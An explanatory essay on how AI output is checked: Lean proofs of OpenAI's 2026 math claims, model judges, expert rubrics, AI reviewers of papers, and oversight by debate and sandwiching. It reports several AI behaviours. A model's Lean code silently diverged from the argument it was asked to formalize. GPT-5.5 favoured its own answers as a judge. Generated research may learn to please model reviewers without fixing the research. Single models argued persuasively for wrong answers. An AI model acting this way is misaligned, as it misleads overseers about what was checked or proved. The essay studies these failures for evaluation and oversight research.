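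According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Lean would catch this kind of sign error. The case also shows why specialists should begin with the manuscripts that others depend on, since one mistake there can invalidate several results.

Published counts of the Lean proofs differ. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives a total of 300, which would be 42% of the manuscripts rather than of the groups. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%. By every count, more than half of the results had no machine check.

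Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. If 42% of the 372 groups have a Lean proof of their main result and 95% of the other 216 main results are correct, about 11 would still be wrong, and nobody would know which. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have released the results with Lean proofs first.

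The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate, because hardly anyone could have read the other manuscripts in a day. Specialists could estimate it by checking a random sample of the results without Lean proofs. If they checked 30 and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be close to 10%, since at that rate a sample of 30 would contain no serious errors about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

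The number of problems solved is also hard to interpret. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups correspond to roughly 9% of them. This is not quite a success rate, since some of the results may be wrong and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also identify the problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can tell which kinds of mathematics the model is bad at.

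### Papers that experts could not read

Unlike the fluent but wrong text described in earlier sections, some of the October manuscripts were correct but hard to read. Melissa Lee, who teaches mathematics at Monash University, describes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) how a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

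Such reactions are natural, because mathematicians receive many worthless proofs from strangers and bad writing is usually a good reason to stop reading. But an unreadable generated proof may be correct, and a Lean proof can give a specialist a reason to keep reading. Many of the manuscripts had neither a Lean proof nor a clear argument, so a specialist would have had to spend weeks on a text that might be wrong.

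The quality varied, however. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones had. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers who spoke to The Verge found nonsensical explanations and some results that others had already published. Bloom had noticed this last problem a year earlier, and Lean can't detect it, because a proof compiles whether or not its result is new.

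Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. He considered only seven of them significant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A count of solved problems weights all 30 equally.

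A specialist can sometimes judge a result's importance from its statement alone. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the function has no zeros with a real part greater than 1/2. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that became narrower farther up the plane. The manuscript claims to rule out all zeros with a real part greater than 7/8.

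Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who proved this theorem would instantly deserve a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that other mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm. Kontorovich needed only the theorem and a knowledge of the field to judge its importance, but his verdict is worth little if the proof is wrong. Judging importance first can still save time by showing which proofs deserve months of checking.

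### The Navier-Stokes paper and its code

A month before the large release, OpenAI had announced its most famous result, which concerns the Navier-Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's model produced a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but the case without one remains open.

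The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

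It was natural to assume that the Lean code confirmed the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two differ. They began with a much simpler example, the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that compiled. Anyone who took the Lean code as confirmation of the original argument would have approved a false proof of a true theorem.

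One of the differences in the Navier-Stokes proof concerns a lemma about undoing an operation N, which combines a function's rates of change in two directions. If F is the original function and N⁻¹F is the result of undoing the operation, the two versions are

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that don't depend on F. To control the result, the paper's version requires a limit on four additional derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires a limit on five. The Lean version is weaker because a function can have a small fourth derivative and a large fifth one.

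The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. Both versions break F into waves and add up their contributions. In the paper, the contributions shrink as the inverse third power of the frequency, which is enough to keep the total finite. The Lean code makes them shrink as the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The two versions also differ in an estimate involving pressure, where both the bound and the argument for it are different.

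Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true, but much more to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in another proof, because Lean has checked only a weaker version of it.

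Comparing a long paper with its code is slow. The team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in this lemma, it found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes. The times aren't comparable because they had told it where to look, but a model could probably suggest passages for a specialist to inspect.

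Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing one paper with one piece of code, or an author from removing the ambiguities.

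The model can also search for a proof in Lean from the start. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues did this with open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. There is then no earlier written argument to mistranslate. Specialists would still have to check the statement, and anyone who wanted to understand the proof would need a written explanation that matched it.

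### The Yang-Mills proof

On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, this one about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only to have proved existence. Its model had produced a written proof on September 9 and finished the Lean version on October 16, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a critic's blog.

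OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross instead of publishing it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. The mathematicians who had advised OpenAI on the earlier release called for the details to appear immediately.

On November 10 the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the code's formal statement matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof. This division of work was sensible, since few people could follow 1,147 pages in two weeks. But readers who hear that five experts approved the proof may think the experts followed every step, when they had relied on Lean for most of them.

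The physicist Edward Witten wrote the official description of the problem with Arthur Jaffe, a member of the committee. Witten called the result a "very important milestone", but he thought it was unlikely to change how physicists work and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off.

On a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, the critic disputes that OpenAI solved even the first part. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* points out that the official description excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes certain properties of the theory. A weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations has a limit, but not necessarily that the limit behaves as the theory should. The critic believes that OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

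To settle this dispute, specialists have to compare the formal theorem with the wording of the problem. Running Lean again can't settle it, because both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree about whether it solves the official problem. The committee's endorsement and Witten's praise are good reasons to take the result seriously, but neither establishes that it meets the conditions for the prize.

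The committee released the written proof later in November. The proof also covers theories beyond pure Yang-Mills, including one that OpenAI had called a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, objects that OpenAI's theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. A physicist could raise that objection without checking the proof, but only after seeing what OpenAI had actually proved.

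Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the code rather than waiting for the written proof. Any of these explanations could differ from the code, as the Navier-Stokes paper did, so a specialist would have to compare each one with the code before relying on it.

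## Using model judges and helping non-experts judge

Lean can check most of a formal proof without an expert's help, but no program can do the same for medical advice or a legal memo. Evaluators who can't find or afford enough experts in these fields often use model judges, sometimes with a rubric that experts have written. Others have lay people judge with a model's help.

A model judge can evaluate thousands of texts overnight at little cost, and it applies the same instructions to every text. But it saves experts' time only if its judgments are close to theirs.

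### Asking a model which answer is better

The simplest method is to show a model two answers and ask which is better. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 each answered every question. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Ten lay judges per field later did the same task.

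| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay judges | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and lay judges, when told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

With only two options, judges who chose at random would agree about half the time. If chance agreement is 50%, GPT-4's 68% agreement with the dietitians corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, and the dietitians' 75% agreement with each other corresponds to 0.50. The dietitians often disagreed with each other, but GPT-4 disagreed with them more often.

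All of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of 4, as they would be if each of the 25 questions counted once. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert improved the total by only one question in each field, which could easily be chance.

GPT-4 agreed more with the lay judges than with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mainly on lay people's preferences. A model judge may therefore share lay judges' weaknesses, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

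The judges' explanations also support this. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked this kind of harmful advice. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could follow.

Models newer than GPT-4 have also disagreed with specialists. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. A group of 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. They chose the better answer on five criteria: accuracy,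 clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every criterion. The models mostly picked the same winner but ranked the other systems quite differently from the physicians. Averaged over the criteria, the rank correlation with the physicians (Kendall's tau) was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Combining the models did not help, since the ensemble's correlation was −0.067.

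Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs to rank. If there were no ties, a correlation of −0.067 means that the ensemble ordered 14 pairs as the physicians did and 16 the opposite way. A judge that picked the physicians' top system on every criterion would agree with them on at least 15 pairs, because the top system appears in three of the six pairs for each criterion. The ensemble must therefore have missed the physicians' top system on at least one criterion.

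GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, although the physicians ranked it last on all five criteria. A bias this strong in one model can distort the ensemble's judgments.

These correlations make the model judges look somewhat worse than they were. The physicians hardly distinguished Claude from Gemini on accuracy, so reversing those two was not a serious mistake. Feng and colleagues also had the models judge with minimal reasoning, and a more careful setup might have done better. The judges usually identified the best tool correctly, but they were not a reliable guide for choosing among the other three.

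The physicians' judgments have weaknesses too. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. None of the researchers work for the company, however, and they analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians who received the email completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge another 2026 study in which 12 physicians scored answers to different questions and rated general-purpose models above specialized tools, including OpenEvidence, on several criteria. How well a model judge agrees with experts can therefore depend on which experts the evaluator chooses and which questions are used.

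### Giving the model an expert's rubric

A model judge needs less knowledge if experts have already decided what to look for. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 legal and financial professionals write 1,100 tasks based on their work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for grading answers. Every criterion had to test one thing, be clearly true or false of an answer, and include all the information a judge would need. The professionals gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

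Here is how a pharmacist might write a short rubric of this kind for a leaflet about ibuprofen:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Warns people who take warfarin not to use ibuprofen without asking a doctor | +10 |
| States the correct maximum daily dose | +7 |
| Advises taking the tablets with food | +3 |
| Claims that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin | −10 |

A perfect leaflet earns 20 points. A leaflet that gives the right dose and mentions food earns 7 + 3 = 10 points if it never mentions warfarin, and 7 + 3 − 10 = 0 points if it claims that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

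With the rubric, the judge only has to check whether the leaflet has a warning, and doesn't need to know that the two drugs are dangerous together. The pharmacist supplied that knowledge when writing the rubric, and judges can now apply it to thousands of leaflets. Any careful reader can use the rubric to find faults they would otherwise miss, including omissions.

To test model judges, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models mark whether GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.589. The average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. They therefore used o4-mini, which was cheaper, to grade the full set.

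The two best models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is much better than GPT-4 did on diet and mental health, but the models, fields and questions all differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the higher agreement. Still, it fits the explanation that applying a criterion takes less expertise than choosing one.

The result also covers only faults that the rubric mentions. Ibuprofen can raise the psychiatric drug lithium to dangerous levels in the blood. A leaflet that called this combination safe could earn full marks on the rubric above, and two judges who applied the rubric perfectly would agree on the score. Experts therefore have to read some of the highest-scoring texts without the rubric and then add any faults it left out.

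### What rubrics can miss

Some qualities are hard to list in advance, such as good judgment about which legal argument to lead with. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether lawyers could recognize better work more reliably with rubrics or by comparing answers directly. For each of 30 legal tasks, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, judgment and other respects. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same kinds of answers in pairs. The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience.

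| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended ranking (Spearman) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of pairs in which the intended better answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Ties on the rubric count as half a win. The correlation for pairwise choices looks much stronger than the share of wins because it pools all the lawyers' choices on a task.

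When Yang and colleagues compared two answers of different quality on a single rubric criterion, both earned the same number of points about three quarters of the time. The weaker answers may have covered most of the required content, but less well.

However, the lawyers may partly have been rewarding length, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 pairs again after replacing the weaker answer to reverse which answer was longer. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the amount by which the preference for better answers exceeded the 50% expected by chance. Removing that part would reduce the pairwise figure from 66.9% to about 56%, hardly better than the rubric's 54%. This correction may be too large, because covering more exceptions can make a legal answer both longer and better.

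The intended ranking is also an imperfect standard, because it comes from the instructions to Claude and not from an independent assessment of each answer. A model told to write an excellent memo may not do so. The study is good evidence that the two methods can give different rankings, but weaker evidence that pairwise choices are right.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with model judges. GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.200 with the lawyers' when both used rubrics, and 0.375 when both compared pairs. The first figure can be low despite the high agreement in PRBench because that study measured agreement on single criteria, while this one compared rankings of answers that the rubrics barely separated. Small differences over a few criteria can easily change such a ranking. GPT-5.4 also deducted enough points for faults to cancel the extra points that better answers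 earned.

A rubric therefore works best for requirements that experts can state in advance, such as a warning about warfarin. It also shows why a text lost points, and a pairwise choice doesn't show this. An evaluator who needs to decide which of two competent legal memos is better should have some lawyers compare them directly, with the rubric available as a checklist.

### Model reviewers of scientific papers

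Reviewing research is a harder test because the reviewer has to find the faults and decide which ones matter. Most earlier studies compared models' scores or recommendations with those of human reviewers, but a model can recommend rejection for the wrong reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals.

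Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the manuscript, supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper.

The scientists, who worked in the papers' fields, first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, then decided whether those that were at least marginally significant had enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

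| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of good criticisms than the best humans, while the other two models had about the same share as them.

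The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models on this measure. A reviewer who lists only the five most important faults will have a higher share of significant ones than a reviewer who also mentions typos. The best human reviewers received 544 ratings that were good on all three counts, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so an author would have learned more in total from the human reviews. The scientists could probably also tell which criticisms were generated, because the models used a distinctive format of a claim followed by quotations and comments. The quotations may have made the evidence look stronger.

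In their comments, the scientists praised the models for checking statistical assumptions and reading code. GPT-5.2 found that one paper described its central equation differently in the text and the algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

The most common complaint was that the models' judgments didn't reflect normal practice in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing all the settings needed to reproduce its analysis. A physicist explained that research groups at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep these settings internal and nobody expects them in a paper. The lay judges who mistook counselors' deliberate repetition for "parroting" had made a similar mistake.

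Models also reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript included an equation and several lines on the correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the models losing track of details as they read many long files.

### Three models are not three independent reviewers

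Kim and colleagues also measured how often reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. They compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by another. About 21% of pairs from two different models matched, versus about 3% of pairs from two humans.

One model repeated about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human did. Three models together repeated 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of making any given criticism, the three would have repeated 1 − 0.73³ = 61%. Each added model therefore contributes fewer new criticisms than it would if the models were independent, as with human reviewers who notice the same obvious errors.

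Models can still add to a human panel. About 26% of their criticisms matched none from the human reviewers, and the scientists considered 82% of those correct. An editor with three human reviewers would gain from adding one model, but would lose about half of the humans' criticisms by replacing all three with models.

### Papers written to please a model

These 82 papers were written for human reviewers. A model reviewer may be less reliable once authors know that a model will read their work. Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that restyling a paper can raise the scores that model reviewers give it. *BadScientist* (2025) used a program to write convincing but unsound papers, and model reviewers accepted some of them.

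These results don't contradict Kim and colleagues, because a model can make useful criticisms of an honest paper and still give a high score to a misleading one. The difference matters most when a developer uses model reviewers to improve generated research, because the system may learn to satisfy the reviewer without fixing the research. Even a strict reviewer is not enough to prevent this. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agent answered its AI reviewers' objections mainly by narrowing its claims.

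An evaluator can test whether a model judge's scores depend on style by having a model polish the prose of some papers without changing their methods or results. If the scores rise, they depend partly on style. An expert should check that the rewriting did not also clarify a confusing explanation, since that would deserve a higher score.

### Helping lay judges

A model can help people judge texts they couldn't judge alone, rather than replace them. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to test whether such help works. Researchers choose a subject in which a model is more capable than lay people but experts can still check its answers. Lay people try to get correct answers from the model, using any help except the experts'. The experts then grade the results. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the lay people's and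 the experts'.

The aim is to prepare for questions where no expert is available or knows enough to judge the answer. If a method helps lay people reach the experts' verdicts on medical questions, it might also help experts judge work that is beyond them. This is only an analogy, since a method could help lay people in this way and still fail to help experts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They did better than the assistant alone and better than people without it. The questions were multiple choice and had known answers, so an answer key could replace the experts.

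A single assistant may argue convincingly for a wrong answer, as the models in Wen and colleagues' reading task did. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model is more likely to win if it exposes the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them all without help.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates about stories that only the debaters could read. Each debater argued for one of two answers to a question about the story, and a program showed the judge which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive,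 which suggests that the correct answer was easier to argue for.

Debate reduced the human judges' errors from 40% to 12%, but these judges could have understood the text if they had been given it. A genuine quotation can settle what a character in a story did, but accurately quoting a medical study may not settle whether two drugs are safe together, because the study may have been too small or included the wrong patients. A judge who can't assess the study may prefer the debater who explains it better.

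Later results suggest that this difference matters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped weaker model judges when the debaters had a text the judges lacked. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to real disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two models or a conversation with one model that argued for a single side. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% over the single model. It helped people with mainstream views more than skeptics, so prior beliefs still affected people's judgments.

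Evaluators could also give lay judges a model's list of possible faults, like the criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study. A lay judge could search the air pollution paper for the correction that Claude Opus 4.5 listed as missing, and dismiss the complaint. But they would have no way of knowing what physicists at CERN normally publish. The list would help most with faults that the judge can check once someone has pointed them out.

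### Measuring a substitute's mistakes

Evaluators need expert verdicts to show that each of these methods works. Without them, they can't tell whether a model judge picked the better medical answer, whether a rubric left out a dangerous drug interaction, whether a model reviewer's criticism is correct, or whether the winner of a debate was right.

Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues publicly released their experts' verdicts, so others can test a new model judge without hiring more lawyers or physicians. *RubriX* (2026), for example, describes a model designed to apply rubrics quickly. Its tests include 29,511 judgments of health conversations by physicians and more than 17,000 verdicts by lawyers on whether a legal answer met a criterion. They also include crowdworkers' judgments of whether a news article supports a summary.

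Public verdicts may not cover the kind of text being evaluated, so the evaluator also needs expert verdicts on a sample of it.

High agreement with those experts can be misleading. Kim and colleagues tested whether models could replace the scientists in rating criticisms. On whether a criticism was correct, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% between two scientists. But most of the criticisms were correct, so based on the published figures, a judge who called every criticism correct without reading any of them would have agreed with the scientists about 89% of the time. The evaluator should always compare a model judge with a trivial judge like this, and report separately how many of the good texts and how many of the bad texts the model recognizes.

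These two rates can also be used to correct a model judge's totals. Let s be the share of faulty texts that the judge flags, c the share of sound texts that it clears, and f the share of all texts that it flags. The share of texts that are really faulty is then approximately

(f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Kim and colleagues used this correction when they counted matching criticisms. They had more than 65,000 pairs to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labeled. It correctly labeled 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. At those rates, it would label about 6% of the pairs from two humans as matching when only about 3% were. About half of the apparent matches would be mistakes, even though the judge was right more than 90% of the time.

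Suppose a hospital uses a model judge on 1,000 leaflets and the judge flags 100. Pharmacists find that the judge flags 70% of faulty leaflets and clears 95% of sound ones. The formula puts the share of faulty leaflets at (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or about 7.7%, which is about 77 leaflets. The judge flagged 54 of these, missed 23 and wrongly flagged 46 sound leaflets.

The pharmacists need enough faulty leaflets to measure the judge's 70% detection rate accurately. A random sample of 100 would contain only about eight, so they should also test the judge on leaflets with planted errors. They can check all 100 flagged leaflets to remove the false alarms, but finding the 23 faulty leaflets the judge missed would mean reading the other 900.

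## Raising the standard as models improve

Even the best judges can't compare systems with a test that all of them pass. The coherence test reached that point by 2021, when ordinary readers could no longer tell GPT-3's short passages from human writing. Evaluators have since turned to harder standards, which form a rough sequence:

| Standard | Judge required | Sign of saturation | What the next standard adds |
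|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent English | Any fluent reader | Readers rate generated and human texts the same | Whether the claims are true |
| Correct answers to checkable questions | Experts to write the questions and answers, then a program to mark them | The best scores are near the maximum and differ by less than the margin of error | Whether a system can do a whole piece of work that has no single right answer |
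| As good as a professional's work | People in the same profession, comparing work without knowing who did it | Professionals nearly always prefer the systems' work and can't rank the best systems | Whether the work gives the field something it lacked |
| A real contribution to the field | Specialists on the question, with time to check | Specialists value typical generated papers as highly as the field's best | Nothing yet |

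A system can meet a later standard and still fail an earlier one. Some of the proofs OpenAI published in October 2026 were correct but almost unreadable. Many uses don't need the last standard. A leaflet about ibuprofen has to be clear and correct, but it doesn't have to teach pharmacologists anything.

### Questions that a search can't answer

GPQA is a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a clever outsider could not answer them by searching the web. Its creators tested this on people who had, or were working toward, a PhD in a different field. These non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Experts in the question's own field got 65% right.

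A lay judge can find some hidden faults by looking things up, but GPQA's results show that an intelligent reader can miss others even after a long search. Someone who can't find the right answer in half an hour is unlikely to notice when a model gives a wrong one.

Developers usually report scores on the hardest part of the set, called Diamond. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an anonymous leaderboard, it contains 198 questions that the experts who checked them answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The leaderboard gives PhD-level experts a score of 69.7%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% for the model. The model therefore beats experts at choosing among four answers to a question that someone else has framed, which is only a small part of an expert's job.

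The test also no longer separates the leading models. The five best scores in OpenAI's table run from 93.7% to 96.0%, a gap of about five questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, provide a way to decide whether such a gap means anything. They call a benchmark, or standard test, saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish and also close to the highest score that seems achievable. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of questions, the standard error of the gap is

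SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n)

For GPQA Diamond, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The gap of 2.3 points is about one standard error, well short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. Comparing the five models question by question might be a little more precise, since they all answered the same questions.

Akhtar and colleagues turn the gap into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete saturation:

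S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

With n = 198, the index is 0.34, which they would label "moderate". But they normally replace n with its square root so that the largest tests don't dominate their comparison, and that raises the index to 0.93, or "very high". When they varied this setting, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but more than four fifths got a different label. The index is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for deciding whether to retire one.

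Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four benchmarks had secret questions. Tests assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, but part of that result follows from the saturation formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.

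### Comparing finished work

Most professional work has no answer key. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) therefore had professionals compare a model's work with that of someone in the same occupation. The OpenAI team recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, with an average of 14 years' experience. These experts wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished work for each, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional at least seven hours.

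For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts in the same occupation read the request and any attached files, then ranked the deliverables without knowing who or what had produced each one. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model could take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

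The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied:

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025, at launch | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The December figure comes from Fortune (2025) and the April figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

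Because ties count in the model's favor, a model exactly as good as a professional would score above 50%. If graders declared a tie in 20% of comparisons, the model would win 40% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. A score of 84.9% could reflect equality only if graders had called about 70% of the comparisons ties.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.42 and 0.32, a wider gap than the one between the percentages. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The automatic grader, which was built on GPT-5, was less reliable on strong OpenAI models.

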